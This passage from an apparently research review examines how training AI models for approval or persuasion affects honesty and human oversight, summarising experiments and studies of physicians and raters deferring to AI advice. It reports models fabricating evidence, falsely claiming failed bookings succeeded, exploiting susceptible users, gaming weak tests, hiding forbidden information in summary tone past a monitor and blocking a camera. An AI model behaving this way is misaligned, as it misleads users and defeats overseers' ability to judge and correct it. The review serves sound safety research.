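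Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides a difference between groups into parts attributed to other measured differences. When they included five features of the text at once, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's lead of about 8 points in compliance, the only statistically significant share. The estimated share for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, so the analysis had few cases in which a human wrote as much as Claude. The quiz therefore gives little reason to think that confident wording explains Claude's lead better than length does.

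Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign persuaders to sound more or less certain, and they counted words without accounting for how they were used. They describe these analyses as exploratory and note that maximizers could be a proxy for some other feature of the models' writing. DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

The 2026 experiments did not support the confidence explanation either. The models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive. They also hedged less, but adjusting for all of these markers did not reduce their lead. Confidence might still matter in a quick quiz, where there may be little evidence to offer, but it doesn't explain why models beat people in longer arguments about policy.

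### More persuasive and less accurate

The checks on the models' claims in 2025 showed that greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (correlation 0.84). Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of all claims did.

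Accuracy fell when the researchers used the most persuasive methods. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points. The later training that made GPT-4o much more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

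Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict, though. Among the open models with identical conversation training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same.

The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims, and not what made the models persuasive. A model that needs 25 claims for one side of an argument may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told Llama 405B to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7, a drop that could be chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction barely changed how much the model made up. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims showed no link with persuasion beyond adding to the total number of claims.

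The researchers also estimated how persuasive a model could be if someone combined every method. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasive effect. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. That works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims in each of the most persuasive conversations and about one in a typical conversation.

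The people being persuaded in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims. Their ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims (R² = 0.89). These too are correlations, but the models differed widely in accuracy, so people had plenty of falsehoods to detect. An overseer who relies on a sense that something is wrong would get almost no warning.

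### Which sources will grow

Some of the advantage has little room left to grow. Models already reply almost instantly, and people can read only so much in a conversation. If each doubling of claims still added about 1.5 points, a person would have to read 74 claims instead of 37 for the model to gain that much. The limit on reading would matter less for an agent that argues with the same overseer every day.

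Larger models are likely to be more persuasive, but the gain of 1.6 points for ten times the computing power is modest. A more recent experiment also suggests slow growth. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in July 2026 with the most effective prompt from the 2025 experiments. They used 60 of the same issues, choosing ones on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. The chatbot moved people who received no special disclosure about it by 12.6 points, compared with an average of 10.6 for that prompt in 2025. The comparison is loose, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured people's views before and after the conversation, without a group that had no persuasive conversation. But the issues were easier and AI had progressed rapidly for more than a year, so a large jump in persuasiveness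 should have been visible.

Deliberate training is a more uncertain source of growth in persuasiveness. People with few resources can do it, since a reward model was enough to make a small open model as persuasive as one of OpenAI's best models of the previous year. It could also go further than it did in 2025. Choosing among 12 drafts can only find the best reply the model already tends to write, whereas reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores would change what it writes.

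OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o also made the model more persuasive and less accurate, though nobody outside the company knows whether persuasion was the goal. A developer who tracked only the size of its models would have missed both changes.

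## What training for approval or persuasion does to a model's honesty

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. A model trained for approval gets no such instruction, so the danger to an overseer depends on whether training for high ratings is enough to produce misleading persuasion.

Models use persuasive techniques without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. But the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which is hard to avoid when giving advice. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, or test which part of the models' training was responsible.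 To find out what training for ratings does, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it.

### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has three steps. First, people rate a sample of the model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgments, because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. Finally, the model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

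In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but training raises the score.

When people rate a model's answers, they can end up rewarding convincing answers instead of correct ones. A rater who can't check an answer has to go by signs of quality, such as a confident tone or agreement with what the rater already thinks. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in a set of Anthropic's training data tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues on philosophical grounds, without experiments, that raters also mark down answers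 that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound as if they know.

The reward model learns whatever predicts the ratings, including the raters' mistakes. It also makes mistakes of its own, but those are less dangerous because people can see that the answers are bad when a model exploits them. If a model exploits mistakes that the raters make too, its answers will fool people.

Training for approval might teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its overall approval rate is 65%. If it makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 65% of them, its overall approval rate rises to 77.5%. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 75%.

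### Raters with a few minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with standard training methods and real evaluators. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. For each question about a long passage, one model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

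For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, and the other was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

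| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

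After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and stuck to one line of argument, whereas before it had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of, even though they spent slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's and wrote slightly more tests for them.

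The programming result is the least surprising, because the researchers had built the evaluators' habits into the reward. The reading task's general reward is better evidence that training can mislead people unintentionally, because its ratings came from ordinary users comparing chatbots. But evaluators on that task did hardly better than chance even before training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far too long to read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The experiment doesn't show how well an overseer would have done with an hour.

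### Feedback from users

Companies can also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the latest feedback.

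Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage that behavior.

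The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy-like setting susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

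This targeting is a particular problem for oversight by one person. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. An agent with a single overseer can also learn to exploit weaknesses particular to that person, and tests with other people might never reveal that it had.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training material. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the model then stopped lying about successful bookings but talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

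Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often a shopping assistant made false claims before and after training on ratings from simulated customers. The assistant, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had product information that the customers did not have. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

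None of these ratings came from real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. But at least one related failure has occurred in a widely used product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. One would expect flattery from a model that learns to please its raters. But the withdrawal wasn't an experiment, so it can't show by itself which part of the training caused the flattery.

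### Rewarding only a change of belief

A rating can reflect things besides persuasion, such as politeness and real usefulness. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed these other influences by rewarding models almost entirely for changing a listener's belief.

They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It received a fixed list of evidence and was supposed to use nothing else, so the researchers could identify invented evidence by comparing its claims with the list. After each turn, the juror stated its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was

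reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encouraged replies in the right layout. Nothing in the reward depended on honesty.

The prosecutors were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them for 100 steps and tested them on 100 trials not used in training. Against a stubborn juror, whose belief in the defendant's guilt started at 0.1, the smaller model raised that belief by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after it. The largest possible increase was 0.9, so the trained model left the juror almost certain of guilt. The larger model raised the juror's belief by 0.37 before training and by 0.86 after it.

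Both models also became much less honest. They invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six afterwards. They misrepresented real evidence more often, and pressured the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Training against the stubborn juror led to more false information than training against a neutral one. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

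Across 8,800 games, the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in belief included misrepresentation, pressure and false information, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could strengthen whichever were easiest for the models.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Instructions and good examples.** They listed the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt, and in some versions first trained the model on honest games. Both reduced misconduct at the start, but most of the benefit disappeared as the model trained for belief change. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew which tactics the prompt prohibited, and they used them anyway.
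- **Penalties.** They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic in a game. Over 200 steps this cut the number of such tactics by more than half, with a larger effect on pressure than on distortion. Persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter.
- **Penalties after good examples.** Training on honest games by GPT-5.4-mini before applying the penalties gave the best results. Unacceptable tactics fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, and persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.
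- **Practice at spotting fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at recognizing invented evidence but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

The penalties may have worked less well than these figures suggest. The model that decided when to apply a penalty also counted the remaining misconduct, so some of the drop could come from tactics it didn't detect. The same model also played the juror, and a human juror might not give in to a demand to update their belief. Much larger prosecutor models might also find honest arguments that these small ones didn't produce.

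Experiments with people have found smaller effects. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for persuasion made open models slightly less accurate, though it could only choose among drafts.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain in persuasiveness from training on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other. The 835 American participants read short texts on ten political issues. Training a small Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.3 standard deviations. Further training on the pairs added 0.03, which could be chance.

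This is weak evidence that training for belief change is harmless. The pairs came from the same arguments the model had already imitated, so it may have had little left to learn. GPT-4's texts were tailored to each reader but did no better than a neutral text. That differs from the results of most other experiments and suggests that the study may have missed real effects. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't measure whether the texts were true.

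### Whether the model's reasoning gives it away

Christiano's second reason for hope was that an overseer could see some of the agent's thinking. In several of these experiments, researchers looked inside the trained models, with mixed results.

Williams and colleagues let their therapy model reason in writing before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It also quite often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit, which an attentive overseer would notice. But training had distorted the reasoning to support whatever earned high ratings, so an overseer who found the justification plausible could approve the advice for the same bad reason.

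Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead evaluators without being deliberately trained to do so. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

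The shopping assistant gives more reason for optimism. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to each answer to a multiple-choice question. Training seemed to affect what it told customers more than what it believed, so an overseer who could question it separately might still learn the truth.

As training went on, the prosecutors in the Old Bailey game became more likely to accept invented evidence as real, and they made this mistake more often when questioned in the middle of a game. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications were honest errors, not deliberate deception. In those cases, reading the model's thoughts wouldn't help an overseer, because the model would be wrong about the evidence too.

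### Rating each step or rating the outcome

Demski argues that an overseer may do better to judge an agent's actions in advance if the agent can influence how things look afterwards. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned step approval into a training method and tested it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximize the sum of present and future rewards:

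reward now + reward at the next step + … + reward at the last step

MONA trains the agent to maximize only

reward now + overseer's approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and training ignores what the agent could gain at later steps. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to take an action that would help it cheat later but looks pointless to the overseer, even if the overseer would never have recognized the cheating.

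Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three small settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. An automatic judge rewarded valid tests but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

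In the second setting, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected each one using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

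In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, approval was based on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The hidden signals returned because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out.

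An agent that can make a bad plan seem good would benefit from this rule. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop one-step misbehavior, such as a flattering answer. Their analysis also shows that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The overseer could ask the agent to explain each action before rating it, but they warn that this makes one-step deception more likely.

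They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. That helps with long projects but less with persuasion, because a single message is already a small step, and Costello and colleagues found that it can have most of the effect of a whole conversation.

*RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), proposes showing raters the outcome before they give a rating. In their training method, a customer, played by a language model, talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. Another model then simulates the result of that decision without seeing the assistant's sales talk, and the customer rates the assistant after seeing the result. Misleading the customer no longer helps the assistant's rating if the simulated result exposes the deception.

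The researchers tested the trained assistants on 200 real people shopping for products with particular features. People gave the assistant trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether their purchase met their needs, and 2.65 afterwards. The assistant trained on outcomes scored 3.69 before and 3.71 afterwards. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchase, was 64% with the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 23% with the one trained on outcomes. An overseer who saw only the immediate ratings could not have told which assistant was misleading people.

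Farquhar and colleagues object that rating outcomes gives an agent a reason to manipulate those outcomes over several steps. They prefer to rate steps in advance and use other methods against one-step deception. Outcome ratings seem better when an assistant helps a customer choose a television, since the customer will find out whether it has the right resolution and the assistant can't change that. But an overseer who approves a long research project may get no clear result for years, and the agent may have helped produce the evidence the overseer uses to judge it.

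MONA also needs another source of approval when a human can't rate every step. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval signal in the camera setting with one that a model had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so the agent may have learned too little to find flaws in the learned approval signal.

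### How closely these models resemble an approval-directed agent

The models that Wei's and Dalmiere's groups trained to change beliefs are the least like Christiano's Arthur, because nobody rated their conduct. An overseer who catches an agent inventing evidence can reject its plan even if they still believe its conclusion, but in the Old Bailey game only the juror's belief counted. The two groups' results are most relevant to the part of an overseer's rating that depends on believing the agent's account.

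The models that Wen, Williams and Liang's groups studied learned from real or imitated ratings, so they were optimized for approval in the sense that matters here. But the ratings were mostly quick reactions rather than the considered judgments that Arthur predicts. MONA comes closest to Arthur's way of choosing, and Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's 2014 proposal as a similar idea. MONA's experiments used automatic approval, however, so the agent had no human overseer to persuade.

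Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models for correctness. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. In the reading task, the "correct" answer was the one that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. That is a fair approximation of what Hugh would say after considering the question at length, so the comparison bears on the value of longer thought.

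Giving individual raters more time was not enough, though. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model also had no time limit, and evaluators still approved 65% of the wrong answers from the model trained with it.

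## Carrying the results over from survey participants to overseers

Overseers may differ from paid survey participants in what they know, what they stand to lose, how much time they have, how suspicious they are and what they can check. They may also work with the same agent every week and share the decision with colleagues. Most of these differences should make an overseer harder to mislead, but the evidence is uneven and some of it suggests the opposite.

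Much of that evidence comes from experiments outside persuasion research, in which professionals or paid judges decide whether to accept a model's advice on questions with known answers. The wrong advice in these experiments mostly consisted of ordinary model errors or mistakes that researchers inserted. An agent that chose its errors to win approval could probably do more damage.

### Knowledge of the subject

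In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' lead over human persuaders was only about a quarter smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). These figures compare models with human persuaders, so they don't show how far a model moved knowledgeable people in total. These people also knew more only relative to other members of an online panel, which is far from expertise.

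An overseer who is inclined to reject a plan resembles the survey participants who started out against a policy. Of those who talked to a model, 48% ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to different groups of human persuaders.

Doctors are a better stand-in for expert overseers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

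The physicians who got the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so those who read the errors may have lost more than 28 points. But every physician in the trial had access to AI, so part of the loss came from missing out on good advice.

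An older experiment suggests that advice can mislead even experienced people without giving an argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category but no explanation, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

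Spitzer's group found more favorable results with real model output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

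In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it didn't. These figures give little support to the study's conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. The step-by-step diagnoses were also right slightly more often (80% of cases compared with 75%), which may explain part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning, although an analysis that adjusted for correctness still favored it.

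A third format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time, even though a list looks more even-handed than a single answer. An overseer who asks an agent to list alternatives may therefore become more willing to accept the first one.

### Ability to check

People defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. This would explain why experiments on explanations seem to contradict each other.

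In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI predictions to help them. When they saw only the predictions, they recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. When they also saw a model's explanation, they recovered from 47.5% and accepted more of the correct predictions. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, so a flaw in the explanation can help the reader see that the answer is wrong.

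*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich et al., 2026) used questions that nobody could settle by reasoning. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a short profile, GPT-4o's prediction and, in most conditions, an explanation. Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy stayed about the same.

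Some of the explanations in Marusich and colleagues' study came from a model prompted to be extremely persuasive. People followed these no more often than neutral ones and took longer to decide. The researchers suggest that people may have found them unconvincing. An overseer would probably notice such crude persuasion too, but training for approval would remove a style that raters dislike.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. High school graduates judged whether AI answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Without an explanation, they accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With an explanation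 that argued for the answer, they accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues' description of such explanations as persuasive but not informative is too harsh on this evidence. With 25 people per group, the 4-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers is well within chance. The model's raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The more worrying result for an overseer is that people who were paid to be accurate still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

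When shown no explanation, people who said they knew the answer immediately judged correctly 80.0% of the time. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance. An overseer who could have produced a plan alone is well placed to judge it, but overseers will want agents mainly for work they can't do themselves.

Expert physicians don't always benefit from seeing a model's reasoning either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a model often kept their first diagnosis or changed to a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning afterwards didn't reduce the problem, though the estimates are very imprecise. Even a specialist may have little to check the reasoning against when diagnosing a rare blood disease.

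People who can check a model's claims often don't, or do it badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some checked its answers by asking the same chatbot again. Only one of the ten experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) checked a model's citations without first coming across an error, although their task was to evaluate the model.

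An overseer whose job is to verify claims should do better than the survey participants, but would have many claims to check. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, a model made about 37 claims in a typical conversation. Checking them at two minutes each would take more than an hour.

### Time and stakes

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong AI advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. They chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have caused either difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure didn't make people assessing pathology images defer to wrong advice more often, but it made the effect more severe when they did.

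More time can also make people easier to persuade. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made a decision before seeing an AI recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to switch from their own decision to the AI's. Extra time probably protects overseers more if they spend it on independent checks than if they spend it rereading the agent's case.

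The evidence on stakes is just as mixed. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice much less often, and those who had advice available answered more accurately. But access to advice still made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake deferred to wrong advice more, though this was only a trend. Both results make sense if stakes make people try harder to be right, because people would then rely more on whichever they trust more, their own judgment or the AI's.

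The stakes in all of these experiments were far lower than in overseeing a powerful agent. The physicians diagnosed fictitious patients, and participants in the 2026 experiments could donate at most £1. Overseers can also have an interest in approving a plan, for instance when rejecting it would delay a product.

### Suspicion

An overseer has good reason to be suspicious, because in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project. But merely knowing that one is talking to an AI doesn't help one resist persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a prominent label to tell some of their 1,500 British participants that their chatbot was an AI. The chatbot moved participants 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 points without it. Nearly everyone had realized that it was an AI anyway.

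A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide its purpose. The effect in this group fell to 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they kept talking slightly longer than the control group.

An overseer of an approval-optimized model can't read such instructions, because nobody wrote any, but a general warning may be enough. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned Americans in a few sentences that models can have motives other than accuracy and may select their evidence. In two experiments with 3,208 people, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would take added no detectable protection.

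Halving the effect of persuasion can restore the right decision. In the earlier example, persuasion added 15 points to plan B and lifted it above plan A, which was really 10 points better. If suspicion halves that boost to 7.5 points, plan A wins, though plan B would still win if the plans were only 5 points apart. Suspicion could also do harm, because an overseer who discounts every argument will turn down good plans that need explaining. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

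Suspicion may help less with questions of fact. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than the 10.9-point drop in the standard version. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the effect. A mostly accurate case against a conspiracy theory may also remain persuasive to a suspicious reader, which would be good news.

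Training might make people wary for longer than a warning does. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who played the part of a model in training had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI afterwards. But the physicians in Pakistan followed bad suggestions even after 20 hours of instruction in AI. Since all of them had the training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

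### Decay and repeated contact

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which could be zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

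Much of the decay may happen early. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. The drop in conspiracy beliefs faded much less, so the rate of decay probably depends on the subject.

Because the persuasive effect decays, a single conversation is unlikely to permanently distort an overseer's views on policy. But an overseer who approves a plan a few minutes after reading the agent's case does so when the effect is near its peak. The agent then carries out the plan, and the overseer can't undo it by later changing their mind. A rating used in training also has a lasting effect, because the model keeps what it learned after the rater has returned to their old opinion.

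Waiting before approving would help if persuasion wore off overnight, but these follow-up surveys came too late to show whether it does. Decay is more useful for decisions the overseer can reverse, because reviewing old approvals after several months, without rereading the agent's arguments, might reveal some that the overseer would no longer give.

An agent that works with the same overseer can also renew its influence before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects of repeated conversations add up as an open question for future research. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help answer it. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed.

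Experience with a model can make people less likely to follow it, or more likely. In the quiz with paid persuaders, people who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer followed it less on later questions. In the mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish trust, and the radiologists then followed many of the wrong ones. An agent that behaves well until a decision matters would benefit from the same trust. Practice with a model also may not make overseers better judges. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI corrected people's false beliefs but gave them no lasting skill at spotting misinformation on their own.

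### Raters who defend choices they didn't make

Approval is only useful if it reflects a judgment the overseer holds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by giving 50 people the standard rater's task of reading two AI answers and choosing the better one. Four times per person, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they chose it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

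One participant preferred a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

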